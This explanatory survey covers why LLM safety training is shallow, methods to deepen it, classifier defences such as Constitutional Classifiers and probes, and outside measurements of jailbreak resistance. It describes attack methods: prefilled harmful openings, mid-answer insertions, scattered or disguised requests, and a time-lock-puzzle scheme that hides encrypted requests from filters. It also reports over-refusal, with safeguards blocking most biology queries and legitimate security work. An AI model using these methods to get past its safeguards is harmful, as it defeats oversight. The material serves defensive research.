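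1. Assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives the next token of every training answer a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.
2. A nearly certain probability hardly responds to changes in the weights. With just two candidate tokens, the sensitivity of a probability *p* to the network's scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. In general the response is at most a constant times √(2ε).
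3. The gradient is a sum with a term for each token. The late terms are small by step 2, so the early tokens contribute nearly all of it.
4. One training step therefore leaves the late probabilities almost unchanged. The assumption still holds in a slightly weaker form, and the argument applies again to the next step.

The base model can already finish a refusal once it is started, so training only teaches it to start one. This also answers the objection that, in pretraining, the later tokens of a new text are often hard to predict.

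The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the averages rose after the first few positions but levelled off near 0.5, far from certainty. In the two-token case, a probability responds most to training when it is at 0.5. They argue that 0.5 is high for an exact token when many wordings would do, and that the measurement supports a softer version of the assumption. That seems fair, because a model can be very likely to refuse even when no single next word is. But the theorem does not cover the softer version. It also requires the total amount of training to be small, which by itself limits how far any part of the answer can change.

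### What changes with reinforcement learning

The June theorem leaves out reinforcement learning, where the answers come from the model in training and a reward depends on the whole answer. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, had treated that case in March. Let *h*ₜ be the harm one should expect from an answer, given its first *t* tokens. Young proved that the contribution of position *t* to the gradient of expected harm is

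$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights. The covariance measures how far the choice of this token goes together with more or less harm. If the first *k* tokens already settle how harmful the answer will be, no later choice makes a difference and the later contributions are exactly zero. Young calls the position *k* the harm horizon. In the invented example, where 1% of answers open compliantly and 95% of those turn out harmful, the opening accounts for about 95% of the variance in harm. Everything after it accounts for the remaining 5%, so the signal there is weak without being zero.

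Young concludes that a shallow model is the best possible solution under the standard objective. This holds if the opening settles whether the answer is harmful, but not if the model can still turn back. The best solution's reward factor, exp(reward/β), also applies to the possible continuations of an answer that has begun badly. Suppose the starting model turns back in 5% of such cases, turning back earns a reward six points higher than continuing, and β is 1. The odds of turning back then grow about 403-fold, and the probability rises from 5% to more than 95%.

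So the objective does reward recovery, at least in theory. Training probably fails to teach it for the reason Qi and colleagues gave, which is that the model seldom writes the bad openings it would need to learn to recover from. The reward model may also contribute. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the features distinguishing preferred answers in human preference data are often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data may not score late recoveries accurately.

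It is less clear how this applies to models that reason before they answer. Their first tokens begin the reasoning, and the choice between refusing and complying may come hundreds of tokens later. Until then, the next tokens are not close to certain and the expected harm is not settled, so neither theorem predicts that the effect of safety training will be confined to the first few tokens. The weak point may move to wherever the reasoning reaches its conclusion. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods, one with added reasoning, on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and found that how a model computes refusal depends on the method as well as the safety data.

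### Attempts to deepen safety training

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the situations missing from its safety training. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. No human labeller would write these examples, because they are not coherent prose. They further trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 harmful requests, starting the response with a broken-off harmful answer half the time, and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Attack success rates on their 330 requests fell as follows.

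| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model's answers slightly worse. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. The retraining helped most against the attack it imitated. The model still failed on nearly one in five requests that used optimised prompts, which an ordinary user could also send. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

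Young's analysis gives these examples some theoretical support. Adding a penalty for failing to recover shifts the log-odds of a recovery word, such as "Sorry", by a fixed amount at each position beyond the harm horizon. If the base model would produce such a word 1% of the time, a shift of 5 raises that to 60%. However, the guarantee covers only the kinds of bad start included in the penalty, and it does not ensure that the text after the recovery word is safe.

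For fine-tuning, the 2024 team took the opposite approach and protected the shallow part. Their training objective kept the probabilities of the first five tokens from changing much, but left later tokens fairly free to change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, against 88.9% with the usual objective. Fine-tuning on harmless data mostly worked as well as before, though Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on school mathematics. This method could suit a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers. It does not protect a model whose weights are public, because attackers can choose their own objective.

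Lyu and colleagues then found that deeper safety training was the wrong goal, or at least not enough. They let a model begin a refusal, then inserted a short piece of harmful text at a random point. The chat version of Llama-2-7B abandoned the refusal and gave a harmful answer more than 75% of the time. Training with recovery examples at the start of the answer reduced this rate only to 18–34%, depending on the length of the insertion. When they also trained on insertions, choosing for each example the position where the model was most likely to go wrong, the rate fell to 3–6%.

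Protection against supplied openings stayed about the same on that model, improved at the longer lengths on Llama 3.1 and got worse on Gemma 2. An ordinary chat user cannot write into the middle of a model's answer, so the attack mainly threatens open-weight models. But it exposes a more general problem, which is that models continue an answer the way it has begun.

Other teams have combined recovery training with additional components. In *SafeThinker*, published in January 2026, Fang, Luo and colleagues attached a small risk detector to a model's final layer. The system refuses requests that look clearly harmful and sends apparently harmless ones to a second version of the model, trained on recovery examples. For uncertain requests, it compares the two versions' probabilities at every token and switches to the second version when they differ sharply. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that supplied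 the opening of the reply succeeded 69% to 82% of the time without SafeThinker and 3% to 6% with it. Five other kinds of attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time with SafeThinker. On Qwen2.5-7B, one kind of attack still succeeded 9.4% of the time.

The twin alone, without the detector or the comparison of probabilities, cut the success rate of supplied openings to 0.6%, lower than the full system did, so most of the protection against that attack came from the 2024 method. The added parts helped against other attacks. One that wraps a request in layers of fiction succeeded 6.6% of the time against the twin and never against the full system. SafeThinker needs memory for a second model, and on Llama it lowered the score for database queries from 97.0% to 92.9%. The team tested only English text.

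*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tries to use shallowness for defence. It argues that if a short stretch of text steers everything after it, the developer should decide what goes there. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then commits to a one-word decision such as "comply" or "refuse" before replying. In the simpler version, reinforcement learning rewards a decision that fits what the conversation is known to be, provided that a reply follows. The paper concentrates on attacks spread over several turns, in which no single message looks dangerous.

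The average share of safe answers across five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Attacks written by people were harder to stop. The Llama model answered only 58.5% of them safely, or 71.1% when a separate model judged the replies during training.

On one test of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama's refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4%, and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but it seems larger than that, because a model that refuses half of such requests would frustrate many legitimate users, including security professionals. The attacks were fixed scripts, and they acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

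Their measurement of the divergence supports the idea that the decisive point can move, though the model was still shallow in a sense. They compared the model before and after this training, using the three-part format both times, and found that the divergence was spread over the assessment, was highest around the decision, and faded during the reply.

### The argument that any remaining behaviour can be prompted

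All these methods make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had argued that rarity is not enough: if a behaviour keeps any probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out. They describe a model's distribution over text, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

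$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight α of the bad component may be tiny. But a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, and every sentence that is more typical of the bad component increases its share. Let *d* be the least average divergence between the two components per sentence. Wolf and colleagues proved that there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

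sentences that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's worst guaranteed level. Take α at two in a billion, *d* at 10 and ε at 0.01, with α and *d* inside the ranges that the team estimated for Llama models. Three sentences are then enough. Safety training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds less than one sentence. So does generating a thousand answers and keeping only the best-behaved one.

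The proof is sound, but it requires more than a behaviour with a probability above zero. The bad component has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and it has to stay distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, at random, whatever came before. No prompt can raise that figure. The model can't be described as a mixture with a persistently harmful component of weight α, because such a component would produce long harmful runs with a probability of about α. This model produces a run of *n* harmful sentences with probability 0.01ⁿ, which falls below any fixed α as *n* grows. The theorem requires a lasting disposition, something like a character that the model can adopt and keep.

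Wolf and colleagues could not extract any such components from Llama 2, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences of text typical of the copy, close to the prediction. A protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, attitudes that are much easier to keep up from sentence to sentence than, say, a correct answer to a technical question. The experiment makes the mixture plausible for personas but does not show whether it applies to dangerous knowledge.

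The team also found that the estimated *d* was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. From this they conjectured that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. The theorem is about a model on its own, but a developer can also limit the length of prompts, as the paper mentions, or have something other than the model check the answer.

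### Recognising harm without refusing

Shallow training explains why it takes so little to turn a refusal into compliance, but not why a disguised request gets a compliant opening. Mismatched generalisation explains that better, since the disguise may fall outside what the safety training covered. Together, the two problems mean that the model fails to refuse at the start and does not correct itself later in the answer. The direct measurements come from fairly small open-weight models. Outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading closed models because they lack access to the versions from before safety training.

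A model may also detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Lyu and colleagues cite Zhao and others, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The harmfulness signal appears while the model processes the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears just after the instruction. An attack could therefore suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. Lyu and colleagues also cite Xu and others, who found that refusal words often remain among the most probable next tokens even during a successful jailbreak.

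The ablations in Ma and colleagues' study support the same conclusion. When the team removed the decision line and kept the written assessment, safety fell on every test. Against attacks written by people, the model did worse than with no defence. Assessing the danger evidently did not protect the model unless it also had to commit to a decision. However, the team did not report how often the assessments were right in the conversations that went wrong, so some of those failures may have come from assessments that missed the harm.

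Fang and colleagues' detector reads the internal state of a model with fixed weights, which gives some idea of how well the model detects harm. The detector reliably distinguished ordinary tasks from openly harmful requests, but most jailbreaks fell in the uncertain range between them. Answers that began with a supplied harmful opening were spread across all three groups, and many were classified as harmless.

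## Classifiers placed around the model

A developer who relies only on refusals has no other defense once a prompt gets the model to start a harmful answer. By early 2025 Anthropic was testing a second layer that does not depend on how the answer begins. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that screen both the prompt and Claude's answer. In one test, the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, using only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Safety training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

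The team's main concern was uplift, which is how much more a model helps an attacker than existing tools do. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as their most successful tester did, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, and an attacker could retry a failed step with a different jailbreak, so the real protection is probably much weaker.

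### Training a classifier from a written list

The training starts from a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's principles. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. The developer then turns the list into a classifier in four steps.

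1. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover the categories on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Language models translate and rephrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and produces new attacks.
4. The developer fine-tunes a language model on all this material, plus a pool of harmless requests, to predict whether an exchange is forbidden.

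To respond to a new threat, the developer edits the list and generates new data. The new data also covers some unusual forms of input that ordinary safety training leaves out.

The 2025 system had an input classifier, which checked the prompt, and an output classifier, which checked the answer as Claude wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as an estimate passed a threshold. Because a single high estimate ends the answer, the team gradually moved during training from grading every estimate separately to grading the highest estimate so far. The classifier can stop a harmful answer partway through, even when a model with shallow safety training may continue it.

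### The tests of 2025

The 2025 results are out of date because Anthropic has replaced both the classifiers and the models they guarded, but later tests have kept much of the same design. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if a language model using a checklist judged that it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

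About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. On a sample of their prompts, the input classifier alone cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards.

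One reported attack at first seemed to get every question answered, but the system had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, because of a fault in the surrounding software, not in the classifier. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

The revised version used in the chemical-weapons test above was much more usable. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it added 23.7% to computing costs. But its list covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader list, the same methods wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

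The paper tested this version only with automated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did before the week ended, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

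### The redesign of January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that many of the remaining weaknesses arose because the two classifiers worked separately. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material, or obtain an answer that looked harmless without the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two of these attacks. The team was worried by the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

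The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This needed 50% more computing, so they put a cheaper filter in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the full classifier. In the final version the filter is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model produces anyway as it reads and writes:

$$p_t=\sigma\big(w^{\top}\psi_t+b\big)$$

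Here ψₜ is the list of the model's internal activations at token *t*, the team learns *w* and *b* from examples, and σ converts any number into a probability. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the full classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes, so together they perform better than two ordinary classifiers.

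Red-teamers tried to make each design answer eight target questions. The table counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the design to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
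| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then full classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and full classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. But these counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

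Most of the reported fall in refusals must have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps the choice of thresholds. Anthropic puts the fall at 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic when the team rebuilt it. The saving in computing is much clearer. The final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, so a developer can easily run it on every request.

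### Fable 5's classifiers and the four categories of cyber use

Anthropic extended this design to cybersecurity when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company trained the new classifiers on forbidden exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks it feared most, and attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. On most interfaces, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 replies to flagged requests instead.

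In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic cited over 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. The system card shows that participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar set of safeguards. Their roughly 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. Fable 5 itself received only about 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own red-teaming agent could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of short, mostly simple tasks.

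The UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get whole tasks. Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It hopes to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

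Cybersecurity is harder to police than chemical weapons because so much of it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until the company has better control over who gets access |
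| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from errors |

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission. A request for help with one can read the same whether or not the owner has agreed, so even a perfect classifier could not reliably sort these requests from their text alone. Anthropic needs access controls to establish who is asking. The boundary between the two dual-use categories also moves over time. A request to find a certain kind of flaw becomes low-risk once other widely available models can find it too, even though the request and Fable 5 are unchanged.

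Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers a harmful request's classifier score from 0.9 to 0.4 out of 1. A system that blocks everything above 0.5 lets the disguised request through. One that blocks everything above 0.2 still stops it, but also blocks every innocent request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

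### The cost of false positives

Innocent requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent requests. Suppose that out of a million requests, 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest blocks 99 malicious requests and about 5,000 innocent ones. About 98% of the blocked requests are innocent, even though the classifier classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly. A flag by itself is therefore poor evidence against a user.

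A wider margin blocks more innocent requests for each malicious one it stops. If the developer catches all 100 malicious requests by letting false flags rise to 2%, the system stops one more malicious request and about 15,000 more innocent ones. That may well be worth it if the one request could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify if the request concerns a software flaw that other tools would have found anyway.

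The averages also don't show that the same people are blocked repeatedly. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. (This is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests.) But the model was close to unusable for biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which covers independent tests, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered.

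In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's list to describe the permitted uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the false positives had evidently come from an imprecise list, and the company could remove them while still blocking dual-use research. Fable 5 still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. In cybersecurity, false positives rose at first, because the classifier that Anthropic retrained after the June bypass flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin because of its greater cyber abilities, but Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

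Anthropic also tried hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company then called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer, but Anthropic expected visible safeguards to cause more false positives.

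### Whether a filter can catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can recognise every harmful prompt. The proof constructs an attacker and a model for which filtering fails. The result is similar to the 2023 argument that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, but more rigorous.

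1. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has a simple model write an innocent-looking prompt, but substitutes an encrypted harmful request for the random numbers. Well-encrypted text looks random, so the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.
2. The encryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which travels with the message. To solve it, one must compute *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ and take the remainder after dividing by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. The attacker chose the primes and can use a shortcut. Everyone else has to square *r* a total of *t* times in sequence, and extra computers do not help.
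3. The target model recovers the random numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. A filter that has to finish much sooner cannot solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 binary digits, the attacker needs a few thousand multiplications and the model needs a billion. Widening the safety margin or blocking prompts the filter cannot read would not help, because the prompt reads as ordinary text and nothing about it looks suspicious.

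The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues also consider a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, any polynomial-time filter fails, even one with more time than the model, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). If they use a public key instead, the result assumes that public-key encryption exists. Another theorem, also based on time-lock puzzles, covers filters that read the model's answers. It applies to harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly.

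These are standard assumptions in cryptography, but they remain unproved. One-way functions and public-key encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. An attack would have to run in polynomial time to refute the assumptions, not merely faster than exponential time. The puzzle in the proof is more fragile, because a large quantum computer could find the primes. Newer puzzles rest on learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers think may resist quantum computers. A model and an attacker who already share a long enough random secret can hide a single request perfectly without relying on any unproved assumption.

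The theorem shows that unfilterable models exist, but the model in the proof is built to decode encrypted prompts, and nothing in the proof implies that Claude could do so. Attacks that scatter a request through harmless material exploit a similar gap much more crudely, and they make the model's answers worse. The proof also assumes that the filter is outside the model. A probe inside the model might detect the request once the model has decrypted it, although the theorem does not guarantee this. Anthropic's move towards probes is therefore consistent with the result, though their lower cost may also have motivated it.

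Giving a classifier more time would also help against time-lock puzzles, though not against secret keys. A monitor that reviews old conversations can take as long as the model did. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new kinds of attack. By the time a conversation is reviewed, the attacker has the answer, but the company can still close the account and update its classifiers.

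### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers protect a model only while someone runs them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can publish a classifier as well, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, and a company that hosts the model for customers may use it. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the classifier out. They can omit a probe just as easily, because it is a separate calculation on the model's activations. The developer never sees the conversation, so it cannot monitor use or restrict accounts. Only the safety training remains, and Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can undo most of it.

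Open-weight models also limit what classifiers on closed models can achieve. When Anthropic investigated the June bypass, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Blocking such requests in Fable 5 inconveniences defenders and barely slows an attacker who can download Kimi. Classifiers are most useful where the closed model is well ahead of open-weight ones. Anthropic uses one classifier to protect that lead, because it fears that a competitor could train a model on Fable 5's answers, reach nearly the same abilities and release the model without safeguards.

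## Two ways of measuring how hard current models are to break

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that this can show that a company is improving, but not how it compares with its competitors. Two outside testers use measures that work for any company. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records how long its experts take to break a model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break it. In mid-2026 both tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol, and only UK AISI found universal jailbreaks.

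### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. The jailbreaks they find work reliably and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The time they needed varied widely. Davies gave rough figures for several comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work.

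| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison shows progress, though perhaps less than the fortyfold difference suggests. The expert broke the older model with an already public attack, so the ten minutes exclude the time spent developing it. For the newer model, the team had to develop its own attack. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is attacking and what they already know.

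The second comparison helps explain why public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict one another. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day that users post other harmful answers from the same model. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of request. Requests about biological weapons are also easier to police than those about dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity. Protection can be uneven even within a subject, and UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

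Open-weight models were the easiest to break. Their attack times were similar to those for the less well-defended closed models.

### Effort matters more than capability

UK AISI found only a weak correlation between models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Even that may overstate the effect of capability, since the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards. The result gives little support to some researchers' earlier hope that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to misuse them.

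The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. The contrast between biology and other subjects supports this better than the correlation does, because it compares results from the same model. That model was about thirty times harder to break on biology, the subject its developer had worked hardest to protect.

UK AISI's testers kept finding weaknesses in 2026. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI later described GPT-5.6 as having its most robust safeguards yet. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company added classifiers that read the model's internal activations and spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

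UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The security company Penligent, which summarises this part of the system card, reports that the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws. They also did not seem to reduce the model's skill at this work. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added mitigations before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

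### The price of a universal jailbreak

In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against flagship models from four companies and counted how many of the attacks were universal. They built the attacks from 67 known building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 without tailoring them to any model.

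The team tested each candidate on up to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were technical requests whose content is dangerous regardless of the stated purpose, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful aim.

To save money, the team tested in three stages.

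1. Each candidate faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72, and a candidate that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The early stages screen out few good attacks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests passes the first stage about 97% of the time. The totals below count every candidate that was universal in at least one domain.

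| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 6.3% of the random candidates were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The random attacks and the expert's did best in the same domains, so the expert had mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

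For Grok, $58 is the average cost of developing an attack that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, exaggerates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. Most of the randomly found attacks were universal in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

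That gap in biology fits UK AISI's view that how well a domain is protected depends on how much effort goes into protecting it. The expert's candidates included ten universal biological jailbreaks of the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none of Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each service rejected them before the model wrote anything. Grok's service rejected more than 80% of the biology requests and Gemini's rejected nearly all of them, but neither rejected any cybersecurity requests. Claude Fable 5's service rejected every request in every domain. Such filters cannot fully explain resistance to jailbreaks, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected hardly any of the chemical requests at this stage and the model still had no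 universal jailbreak in that domain.

### How reliable the counts are

Three automated graders judged every answer. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if they agreed that it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful points on a prepared checklist. Timm and colleagues checked the graders against people's judgments of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people considered safe and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

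The graders' misses matter because an attack has to score at least 75% to count as universal. In biology, the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks in the sample. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The misses evidently are not spread that evenly, because Grok 4.3 had ten universal biological jailbreaks. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good protection than it would be in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11%.

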